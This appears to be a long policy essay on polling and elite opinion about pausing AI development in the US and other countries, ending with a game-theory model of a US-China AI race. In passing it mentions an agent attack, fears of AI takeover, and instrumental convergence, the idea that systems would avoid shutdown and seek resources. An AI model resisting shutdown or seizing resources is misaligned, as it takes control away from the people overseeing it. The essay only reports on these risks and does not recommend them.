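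People who expect an AI takeover can reply that a softened warning is inaccurate, and that people should be told the truth even when it is distressing. A campaigner who fears extinction but talks only about jobs hides her main reason for wanting a stop. Her listeners then have little reason to prefer a stop to retraining schemes, and they may feel deceived when they learn what she fears.

A warning can also offer a remedy, as when a doctor tells her patient that surgery might work. Sanders does this when he compares AI development to racing towards a cliff and calls for hitting the brakes. A warning like this is both frightening and hopeful, so it largely avoids FrameWorks' objection. The advice to present AI as a product under human control is harder to follow, because these campaigners fear that humans won't control future systems.

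### Support without belief in a takeover

Some Americans already favour a pause without being very afraid of a takeover. In Public First's September poll, 48% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and 31% favoured continuing it, The Blaze reports. Only 37% thought AI posed a significant risk of destroying humanity or would almost certainly do so, so at least 11% must have favoured a pause without seeing more than a moderate risk. The true share is probably larger, since some people who see a significant risk will have opposed the pause.

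Other complaints about AI are more widespread than fear of a takeover. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. About 60% of voters support limits on new data centres, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Talking Points Memo argues that opposition to data centres and fear of extinction are different kinds of hostility to AI, so removing one may not remove the other.

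The difficulty is that governments can answer most of these complaints without stopping anything.

| Complaint | What might satisfy it | Could companies still build more powerful AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher electricity bills | Making data centres pay for their own power | Yes |
| Criminals using AI | Checks on who may use it | Yes |
| Distrust of company leaders | Independent audits | Yes, if they pass |
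| Fear of losing a job | Retraining, or a halt to further automation | Yes with retraining, probably not with a halt |
| Fear of a takeover | A stop, or safeguards that people trust | Only with the safeguards |

One musician at the London march suggested a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses of AI. His scheme might end the frivolous uses that annoyed many marchers, but it wouldn't stop a company from training a superintelligence for medical research.

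People who fear for their jobs have the best reason to stay in a coalition to stop AI development, because a pause would keep AI at its current abilities. An accountant whose work AI can't yet do would keep her job longer. A translator who has already lost most of her clients would gain little, and might prefer money for retraining.

The House passed a bill on the electricity costs of data centres in the same week that Republican lawmakers told reporters they took AI's dangers seriously. Raw Story notes that the bill did not address researchers' fears of an existential disaster, and that the House then left until after the midterm elections. If a later bill combined a pause with cheaper electricity and independent audits, its sponsors might drop the pause to win over the industry's allies. Supporters who feared an AI takeover would have to be numerous or stubborn enough to prevent that.

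## What experts, company leaders and politicians want, and whether voters follow them

The argument's fifth premise is that elites either support stopping AI development or follow the public if they don't. So far only a minority support a stop. Most of the politicians and company leaders who say they fear advanced AI want companies to slow down or accept supervision, but not to stop, and the president of the United States calls the danger a hoax. His opposition could also change public opinion, because many voters take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from their party's leaders.

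| Position | Some of the people who hold it | Main reason they give |
|---|---|---|
| No new limits | Donald Trump, David Sacks | America would lose its lead over China, and existing law already covers the companies |
| Safety rules while development continues | John Thune, Josh Hawley, Ted Lieu | Some risks are catastrophic, and people must be able to switch AI off |
| Slowdown | Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk | Agents may soon do damage that nobody can contain |
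| Conditional pause | Will Fithian, Leo McKee-Reid | Society needs time to prepare |
| Pause now, and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar, Yassamin Ansari | People could lose control of AI for good |

### AI researchers disagree about speed

In autumn 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. As mentioned earlier, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, put the risk at 10% or more.

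These researchers were much more divided about speed than the public is. Grace asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. About 5% chose "much slower", the answer closest to a stop. In polls, nearly two-thirds of American adults say AI is moving too fast.

Only about 15% of the researchers Grace invited took part. If people who worry about AI were more likely to answer, the survey exaggerates how worried the field is. At the extreme, if nobody who ignored the invitation would have given a 10% chance, the 38% would shrink to about 6% of everyone invited (0.15 × 0.38). That extreme case is very unlikely, because the invitation said little about the content and Grace offered to pay participants. But we can't know from the survey exactly how many researchers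 are frightened.

Wording affected the experts' answers too. When the question asked specifically about humans being unable to control AI, the median rose from 5% to 10%, even though a disaster caused by loss of control can't be more likely than a disaster caused by AI in any way. Many researchers have also never studied the takeover argument. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a paper published in 2025, and only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to avoid shutdown and gain resources. Yet 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field's sample is small, but it suggests that a low estimate doesn't always mean a researcher has considered the argument and rejected it.

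Experts and the public agree more about regulation than about AI's likely effects. The Pew Research Center surveyed about 1,000 American AI experts in 2024, and 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But 56% of the experts and 58% of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would regulate it too much.

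Both surveys predate the Hugging Face incident by about two years or more, and researchers may have become more worried since. The most famous researchers have disagreed for years, so politicians on either side can cite an eminent scientist. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, according to Common Dreams, and recently said that Congress had "maybe a year" to act. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, said in 2023 that fears of an AI takeover were preposterous, and compared AI to jet engines, which engineers made safe by improving them.

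### Why company leaders want to slow down together

In early September 2026, a warning from former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon spread widely online. He said that AI developers were "gambling with our lives" and that unless they slowed down, there was a strong chance everyone could die in the immediate future, according to CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*. Days later, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*, he wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack might be able to take over the entire internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

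Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate internationally, all of which would let development continue. Altman said he agreed, but that pacing development does not mean halting it. He also announced that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until 2027 because of safety concerns. The delay costs OpenAI something, which makes his warning a little more credible, but many listeners still suspect the companies' motives.

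The leaders want coordination because slowing down alone is risky for a company. Suppose one laboratory spends an extra six months testing a model while its rival releases a similar one. The careful laboratory loses customers and perhaps its best engineers, and the public is hardly safer, because the rival's model is in use anyway. If both spend the extra time testing, neither falls behind.

Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, replied that companies frightened by their own unreleased models should simply slow down. He told them to stop pretending that antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, "has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". He also pointed out that companies could face huge lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. In his view, this gives them a selfish reason to want an official approval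 process to replace liability.

Sacks is right that a company can slow down by itself, and that an agreement among the richest AI companies could keep out smaller competitors. But his answer leaves the rival in the example free to carry on. Lawsuits are also a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay out more than it has, and after a successful AI takeover there might be no court to sue in.

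Other people in the industry think the warnings are wrong or harmful. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. He complained that Amodei believed AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it, and argued that open development was safer. Nvidia would lose sales if development stopped, so he too has a motive for his opinion. Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter Capital, told CBN that the warnings were "hyperbolic scare tactics" and that he suspected a political agenda behind them.

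In November Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He called for the whole industry to act differently but didn't say that Meta would slow down. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, criticised him for this. Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the government to negotiate a deal with China. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, also supports a temporary global pause. Both positions are less common among people who run large AI companies than among others.

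### Republicans against their president

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's letter, Trump wrote in a series of posts that "AI taking over the World" and destroying humanity was a hoax. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also accused unnamed people of benefiting China through a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump put fear of AI in the same category as climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments.

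Trump's case is partly about China. He said that whoever wins AI wins, that America is ahead, and that the government already has enough criminal and regulatory power over the companies. He was less absolute the same day, when he phoned into an interview with Huang at a technology conference. He said the country had to be "a little bit careful", but that didn't mean stopping an industry.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also rejects a moratorium because he thinks China would overtake the United States, but he told reporters that the country still had to make sure models were safe. He later defended Trump's talk of a hoax by interpreting it narrowly. According to Raw Story, Johnson said the hoax was the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years, and he suspected that the alarm had something to do with the election, which was 49 days away.

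Several Republicans openly disagreed with Trump. "It's not a hoax," said Senator Thom Tillis, who had decided to retire and so had little to fear from Trump's supporters. Senator Kevin Cramer called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". Representative Ralph Norman also rejected the word "hoax", and Representative Jeff Van Drew said lawmakers should not be cavalier. Hawley and Representative Nick Langworthy argued that Congress has a legitimate role in regulating AI, and Thune, the Senate Republican leader, was working with Democrats on legislation against catastrophic risks such as AI-designed biological weapons.

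Republicans were divided well before Trump's posts. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year block on state AI laws from Trump's own tax and spending bill, after 17 Republican governors had objected to it (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (Axios, March 2026) reported that Republican members of Congress disagreed about how AI affects voters and children. But the Republicans who called the danger real in September want evaluations, audits and a way to switch systems off, and none is on record there as wanting to stop AI development.

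Most senior Democrats want something similar. Barack Obama urged his party to make AI central to its agenda and produce a framework for "a very public conversation". Hillary Clinton wanted a commission to work out quickly how to regulate AI sensibly, and a plan to enlist the Chinese. The campaign for a ban comes from the party's left. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives in Congress want potential presidential candidates to treat a ban as a priority. Sanders argues that if some of the world's leading scientists think AI could escape human control with catastrophic results, people should do everything in their power to prevent it. His critics on the left include Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist who says superintelligence isn't coming and that the real danger is authoritarian people using AI.

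Journalists have twice tried to record what every member of Congress thinks about AI, and their results seem to conflict. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rated members from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster), based on their votes and public statements. The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They differed clearly only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. But NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* called its results "strikingly partisan".

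Part of the conflict may come from using averages, which can be similar even when the parties' members differ. Ten senators who all score 3 on safety have the same average as five who score 1 and five who score 5. Members may also be more partisan when they talk about AI than when they vote on it. NOTUS reports that as late as 2024 a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats agreed on 85 recommendations, which all 24 members sponsored. Agreement was probably easier when few voters were paying attention.

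### How voters take opinions from politicians

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller explained how leaders change public opinion. A person must first receive a message, which means hearing and understanding it, and then accept it. The chance that the message changes her mind is the chance that she receives it multiplied by the chance that she accepts it after receiving it.

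People who follow politics closely hear more political messages, but are also better at rejecting those from the other side. A Democrat who reads the news every day will hear that Trump calls AI fears a hoax and dismiss it because he said it. One who half-listens to the radio probably won't hear it, but if she does, she may not notice who said it. Republicans have no such reason to reject the message, so the more closely they follow politics, the more likely it is to persuade them.

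The table applies this to people who currently say AI is developing too fast. All its percentages are invented.

| Party and attention to politics | Hear Trump's message | Accept it once they hear it | Change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans, low | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Republicans, medium | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Republicans, high | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Democrats, low | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Democrats, medium | 60% | 10% | 6% |
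| Democrats, high | 90% | 2% | 2% |

If each party has equal numbers of people at each level of attention, Trump's message changes the minds of about 28% of these Republicans and 5% of these Democrats. If 56% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats said "too fast" beforehand, about 40% and 65% would say so afterwards, and the gap between the parties would grow from 12 points to 25.

Suppose Republicans also hear Tillis and Cramer say the danger is real, and this halves their chance of accepting Trump's message. In the example, only 14% of Republicans then change their minds, about 48% still say "too fast", and the gap grows to 17 points instead of 25. A few dissenting senators could therefore matter a lot if Republican voters hear them, but Trump has a much larger audience than Cramer.

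Zaller's best-known evidence comes from the Vietnam War. In the mid-1960s leaders of both parties supported the war, and liberals who followed politics closely supported it more than inattentive liberals did. After prominent liberal politicians turned against the war, attentive liberals did too, and came to support it less than inattentive liberals did.

In an experiment in early 2017, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Republicans that Trump supported a liberal version of a policy and others that he supported a conservative one. Both claims were believable because he had made both kinds of statement. Many respondents moved towards whichever position they were told was his. But party cues have less influence when people know more about the policy. In experiments that John Bullock published in 2011, people who read a detailed description of a policy generally relied on that description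 at least as much as on which party supported the policy. A ban on superintelligence is new to most voters, so for now they have little to go on besides party cues.

On the other hand, Americans don't trust either party much on AI, which should make them slower to accept what party leaders say about it. In March 2026, NBC News found that 20% of registered voters thought Republicans handled AI better, 19% chose Democrats, and 33% said neither did a good job. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild 2026) reports that Republicans had a small advantage in a September poll by the New York Times and Siena. In an AP-NORC poll published by the Los Angeles Times, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to handle it.

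### The party gap before and after Trump's posts

In June 2026 Democrats and Republicans gave almost the same answers about keeping AI under human control. In the AP-NORC poll, reported in October, they differed by more than 20 points on whether AI was developing too fast. These results don't show that Trump's posts widened the gap, because the questions were different and large gaps had already appeared on other questions before he posted.

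| When | Question | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI will threaten humanity's future | 60% | 53% | Eichen and colleagues |
| March 2026 | Negative view of AI | 56% | 33% | NBC News |
| March 2026 | Very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| June 2026 | The most powerful AI needs an off switch | 88% | 83% | AI Policy Institute |
| June 2026 | A temporary ban is better than no regulation | 73% | 56% | AI Policy Institute |
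| July 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 56% | YouGov |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Pause AI development | 58% | 44% | The Blaze |
| 18–21 September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| Reported October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | About three-quarters | About half | Los Angeles Times |

(The Blaze's figures, from Public First's poll for Politico, compare people by how they voted in 2024.)

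The partisan gap depends heavily on what pollsters ask. The AI Policy Institute called partisan differences "negligible" in June and said the widest was 11 points, on export controls. But its results also include the 17-point gap on a temporary ban, and 63% of Democrats, compared with 49% of Republicans, would rather have no local data centre than one without AI rules. The small gaps came mostly from statements that nearly everyone agreed with. Similarly, a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that between 84% and 87% of Republicans, Democrats and independents saw at least some risk to society from AI.

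Democrats and Republicans differ more in how worried they are about AI than in whether they are worried. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, the share who were very concerned was 21 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. If we add people who were somewhat concerned, the gap falls to 11 points (89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans).

No pollster seems to have published results by party for the same question from just before and just after 14 September. The closest comparison is between YouGov's *Plus polling on AI, military spending, nuclear energy, and nuclear weapons* (2026), from late July, and the AP-NORC poll. Their wording is similar, and the gap between the parties grew from 12 points to over 20, which is about what we would expect if Trump's posts had a modest effect. But about 11% of YouGov's respondents gave no opinion, and if unsure Republicans in the AP-NORC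 poll mostly chose "about right", that alone would widen the gap a little.

Questions about strong concern suggest that the posts had much less effect. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that the parties differed by 24 points on whether AI's risks were very serious, in a poll taken four to seven days after the posts. Six months earlier, Quinnipiac had found a gap of 21 points on a similar question. Republicans had hardly changed, at 29% compared with 28%. CBS News, which interviewed people two to four days after the posts, reported that views didn't closely follow partisanship.

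The longest series, YouGov's on AI ending humanity, suggests a slower change. The gap between liberals and conservatives opened after 2023 because liberals became more worried, while conservatives' worry hardly changed. Another series shows an early fall in concern among Republicans. In June 2025, about half of each party was more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Prorevnews (2026), a blog that reprinted the results, reports that this share had fallen 9 points among Republicans since 2023 and had grown among Democrats. Some Republicans may have become less concerned because their party had taken over the government.

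Republicans and Democrats with similar fears can still want different policies. Those figures come from Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, whose title adds that the parties differ on regulation. In Public First's September poll, which overlapped with Trump's posts, 17% of people on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Yet The Blaze reports that support for a pause was 14 points lower on the right. A likely reason, according to Goddard (2026) in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, is that Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead of other countries. Even so, more of them favoured a pause (44%) than carrying on (40%), though the difference is too small to be sure of.

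In an April 2025 poll, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. Eichen and colleagues, who ran the poll, concluded that party made no significant difference to support after adjusting for traits such as age, income and ideology. But ideology and party overlap so much in the United States that adjusting for ideology also removes most of the effect of party. A politician counting votes needs the unadjusted figures, because they show how many voters in each party want strict regulation.

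### How climate change became partisan

American opinion on climate change shows how opinion on AI could change over a longer period. In 1997, about half of Democrats and about half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only around four in ten Republicans did. The scientific evidence had become stronger in the meantime. Most of the gap came from Democrats becoming more worried, as with the gap YouGov found on AI.

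Politicians probably caused much of the split. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of American news coverage and found more messages about climate change from Democratic politicians than from Republican ones. Republican voters seem to have become sceptical partly in reaction to Democrats, such as Al Gore, who championed climate action. If AI follows that pattern, Obama's advice to put it at the centre of the Democratic agenda could reduce Republican support for the cause, even if Trump never mentioned it again.

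Trump also invites the comparison by listing both dangers as hoaxes. The Defense Department reinforced it in September by publishing a graphic that promised "Americanism, not effective altruism", a reference to the philanthropic movement that has funded much of the research on AI takeover. The graphic gives Republicans who have never heard of the movement a reason to see AI safety as the other side's cause.

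But AI differs from climate change in ways that may make its danger harder to turn into a Democratic cause. Oil and coal companies spent decades casting doubt on climate science, whereas the heads of several leading AI companies are warning about AI themselves. Republican voters also don't depend on AI companies for work in the way that many depended on coal mines and oil fields, and many are as worried about their jobs as Democrats are.

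Republican politicians who accepted climate science became rare only gradually. John McCain proposed limits on carbon emissions and still won his party's presidential nomination in 2008. Two years later Representative Bob Inglis of South Carolina, who had called for a carbon tax, lost his primary by more than two to one, partly because of his views on climate. Republicans who break with Trump over AI will be safer as long as their voters share their worries. But a conditional pause might have to last for many years, and Republican voters moved away from Democrats on climate change in only about a decade.

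## Opinion in other countries and support for an international agreement

Mike Johnson rejects a moratorium because he thinks China would overtake the United States, but a stop that China also joined would largely answer that objection. People who fear an AI takeover also want China included, because an uncontrollable superintelligence built there would endanger Americans just as much. A stop by the United States alone would delay superintelligence somewhat, because American companies are ahead. But engineers could move to a country without a ban, and investors could follow them.

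Each public's support for stopping may depend on what it expects other countries to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of Americans would back a stop that China joined but only 40% would back one that China ignored, and that Chinese opinion splits the same way depending on what the US does. If each public expects the other country to carry on, most people in both countries would not back a stop, even though most would back a joint one. Conditional cooperators in public goods games, who contribute only if they expect others to, can fail to cooperate for the same reason.

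### Britain, Europe and other democracies

Public First's September 2026 poll for Politico covered Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain as well as the United States, with over 2,000 people in each country, according to IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Respondents chose between saying that AI was already good enough and development should pause to reduce the risks, and saying that it should continue because more powerful systems would bring significant benefits. Between 45% (in Germany) and 51% (in Britain) chose the pause, and between 31% and 40% chose to continue. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the poll, says a majority wants a pause. This slightly overstates the result, since only Britain passed 50%, and by less than the margin of error.

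Support for a pause in the United States (48%) is fairly typical of the six countries. However, 17% of Americans said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, compared with an average of 12% across the six countries.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, told Politico that people's fear of AI was outpacing their experience with it. In every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents had used AI rarely or never. Chilson expects people to relax as they use it more. But most of the frequent users in Annenberg's American interviews also thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, so using it more may not change people's views on policy.

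In Britain and Canada, 53% would accept falling behind other countries for the sake of safety, while nearly half of Trump's voters said the United States should not accept this. The concession is easier for Canadians, whose country does not lead in AI, but it would also do less to reduce the danger. The European Union has almost no companies building the most advanced models, with France's Mistral the main exception, so nearly all the work would continue if only Europe stopped. European governments do have one strong source of leverage, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

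British polls give fairly similar results. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports an Opinium poll from September 2026 in which 37% wanted to pause the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards were in place and 18% wanted to stop development altogether. The combined 55% is close to Public First's 51%. Support was already high before that month's warnings. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) describes a YouGov survey of 2,344 British adults in January 2025, in which 60% supported prohibiting AI smarter than humans. ControlAI campaigns for such a prohibition and chose the questions, but its milder proposals had more support, with 87% in favour of a safety regime for AI development.

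Australians also resemble Americans in preferring a middle course. In Minderoo Foundation's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), the most popular option was a "balanced approach" to regulation. When the pollsters removed that option, 69% chose strict rules over minimal ones.

Opinion in continental Europe is less settled. A survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries by the pollster Mandate, discussed in Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, found that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already having negative effects on society, compared with 35% of continental Europeans. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% were neutral or didn't know. Many of the Germans who chose a pause in Public First's poll may therefore have had no firm opinion, and a popular politician could probably persuade them to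 support or oppose one. The Social Europe article concludes that Europeans want rules rather than bans, but it cites no survey question about a ban.

AI may be a higher priority for people in other countries than for American voters. In June 2026, Public First asked over 18,000 people in 15 countries about their main concerns for the next five years. GZERO Media (2026) reports that just over a third included AI development, more than included immigration. In Jain's American poll, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, though that question didn't ask about the next five years.

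### Russia and China

China was not among those 15 countries, and there are few polls from the two countries most often named as America's rivals. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of the survey literature, focuses on North America and Europe and warns against generalising from those regions.

The Russian Field polling group and Naked Science, a popular science outlet, surveyed 1,800 Russian adults online from 3 to 6 November 2026. They asked whether fears that AI could escape human control as it develops further were justified or exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026), 18% said definitely justified and 41% said probably justified. These add up to 59%, though the newspaper rounds the total up to "over 60%". Another 31% called the fears exaggerated. Older people were more worried, with 68% of those over 60 calling the fears justified, compared with 49%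 of those under 30. The question is closer to the subject of an AI takeover than most American poll questions, but it didn't mention any policy, and a person can think a fear is justified without thinking the event is likely.

The available evidence suggests that people in China are more optimistic about AI than Americans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment also found a weaker preference for safety over innovation in China than in the United States. Neither result measures Chinese public support for stopping AI development.

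People in both countries may hide opinions that could get them into trouble. Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many do. They give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, such as support for the government. Everyone says only how many statements they agree with. If the average is 3.0 with the sensitive statement and 2.4 without it, about 60% agree with it, though nobody has revealed their own answer. In a study published in 2024, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that over 90% of Chinese respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did in list experiments. In a similar study in Russia in 2015, Vladimir Putin's approval was only about 10 points lower in list experiments than in direct questions, but that was before the censorship laws of 2022.

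Russians can answer a question about whether AI is dangerous much more safely than one about Putin, so the 59% figure for Russia probably reflects mostly sincere answers. The Chinese figure is more doubtful because the government promotes AI as a national achievement, and people may give optimistic answers to appear loyal. Ipsos also warns that its Chinese respondents are richer, more urban and better educated than the general population. Where the state controls the news, sincere opinions also depend partly on which warnings about AI people are allowed to hear.

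The opinion of China's leaders matters far more than Chinese public opinion to whether the country would agree to stop AI development. The leaders could accept an agreement without winning a vote, and could refuse one that most Chinese people wanted.

### Support for shared rules

In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, American voters supported working with other countries on shared safety standards by 55% to 26%, with 19% unsure. Independents were the most favourable, at 60% to 16%.

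That majority is small compared with the AI Policy Institute's other results. In the same survey, 71% of voters supported mandatory safety tests before release, and 64% supported export controls to keep AI from China, Russia and other adversaries. Export controls therefore had more support than agreeing rules with other countries, which 55% supported, though at least 19% must have supported both (64 + 55 − 100).

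This question was about standards, so it doesn't measure how many people would support a treaty to stop AI development. It also included the objection that China would carry on regardless. A treaty that China had signed would remove that objection but raise another, that China might cheat. In Bechtel and Scheve's experiments, support for climate treaties rose when more countries joined and independent monitors checked compliance, which suggests that an AI treaty with both features would get more than 55% support.

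Support for an agreement could also depend on who monitors it. In a 2025 survey of many countries, Pew Research Center found that people tended to trust the European Union to regulate AI more than they trusted the United States or China. Among Americans, 44% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not.

### When stopping would serve a country's own interest

Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that governments don't need to trust or like one another to agree to ban superintelligence. He writes that no state gains from a technology nobody can control, so all of them could in principle accept a ban. The usual reply is that each state would still gain by cheating.

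*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when that reply is wrong. In its model, two countries each choose either to race towards superintelligence or to pause to make it safe. A country that races is more likely to get there first, but if it does, there is a 15% chance that its system escapes control and ruins both countries. A country that pauses removes this risk from its own system. The pause is temporary, so one country eventually gets there first even if both pause.

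Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival whose system is safe is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser benefits just as much) to 1 (the winner takes everything). A catastrophe costs *C*, which can be larger than 1. If a country wins with probability *p*, its expected payoff is

*p*[*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (1 − *p*)[*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

where *s* is the chance that its own system would be safe and *r* is the chance that its rival's would be. Each is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

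The table applies this formula to two equally capable countries when the winner takes everything. It uses the lower of the paper's two levels of technological uncertainty (σ = 0.1). At that level, a country that races while its rival pauses wins about 82% of the time.

| Your country | Rival | Your payoff if *C* = 1 | Your payoff if *C* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 |
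| Pauses | Races | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.03 |

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good (*C* = 1), a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Both countries therefore race and get 0.28 each, although each would have got 0.50 if both had paused. If a catastrophe is three times as bad (*C* = 3), a country does better by pausing if its rival pauses, so neither gains by cheating. But it still does better by racing if its rival races, so two governments that fear a catastrophe could still race because each expects the other to.

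In general, pausing alongside a pausing rival pays when

*C* ≥ [*W* ÷ (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *q* − 1

*s* is the safety level of a country that races (0.85), *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice, and *B* = (1 − *s*) ÷ σ measures how much racing speeds a country up. For the countries in the table, *C* must be at least about 1.6. For pausing to be worthwhile even against a rival that races, *C* must be about 8.9.

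If leaders believe the 15% estimate, the condition looks easy to meet, because human extinction is surely more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If they believed 5%, the median estimate in Grace's survey of researchers, the threshold would rise to about 2.9. If a president thinks the danger is a hoax, *C* is multiplied by zero, and it makes no difference how bad extinction would be.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, but much of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024. It includes Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

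### Cheating, and the size of the prize

The model supports Johnson's worry when one country is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. With *C* = 3, the leader should pause whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway and has more to fear from an accident. The country behind should race, because its best chance to overtake is while the leader pauses. It would prefer to pause only if *C* were above about 3.6.

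Even between equals, a government has to judge whether its rival has really paused. In the table's *C* = 3 case, pausing is worthwhile only if the government thinks there is at least a 48% chance that its rival will pause too. If *C* is 2, the threshold rises to 79%. The paper mentions verification only in a footnote, as a practical obstacle, but judging by these thresholds, it could determine whether a government pauses.

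Inspectors could look for the many chips and large amounts of electricity needed to train an advanced model. Few factories can make the chips, and the electricity use is hard to hide. It's much harder to tell from outside whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one for users. Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power, so a secret project would get smaller every year. Soviet missile silos were easier to monitor because they stayed where American satellites had photographed them.

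If the prize is large enough, countries would race even under perfect inspection. Because *W* can't exceed 1 in the model, losing safely is never worse than zero. But an American president might think that living under Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as winning would be good, and a Chinese leader might think the same about American superintelligence. Setting *W* to 2 represents this view and raises the threshold for equal rivals from 1.6 to about 4.2. At *C* = 3, each country would then race even if it knew for certain that the other had paused. A permanent ban might work better than a pause here, since neither country would win the prize if both obeyed, but the model doesn't cover a permanent ban.

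### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by November 2026

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in the United States in late September. The White House then announced a Super Intelligence Dialogue, which would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to disclose.

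Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on how serious one must be before they tell the other side. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, and in the model, racing is most tempting for a country in that position.

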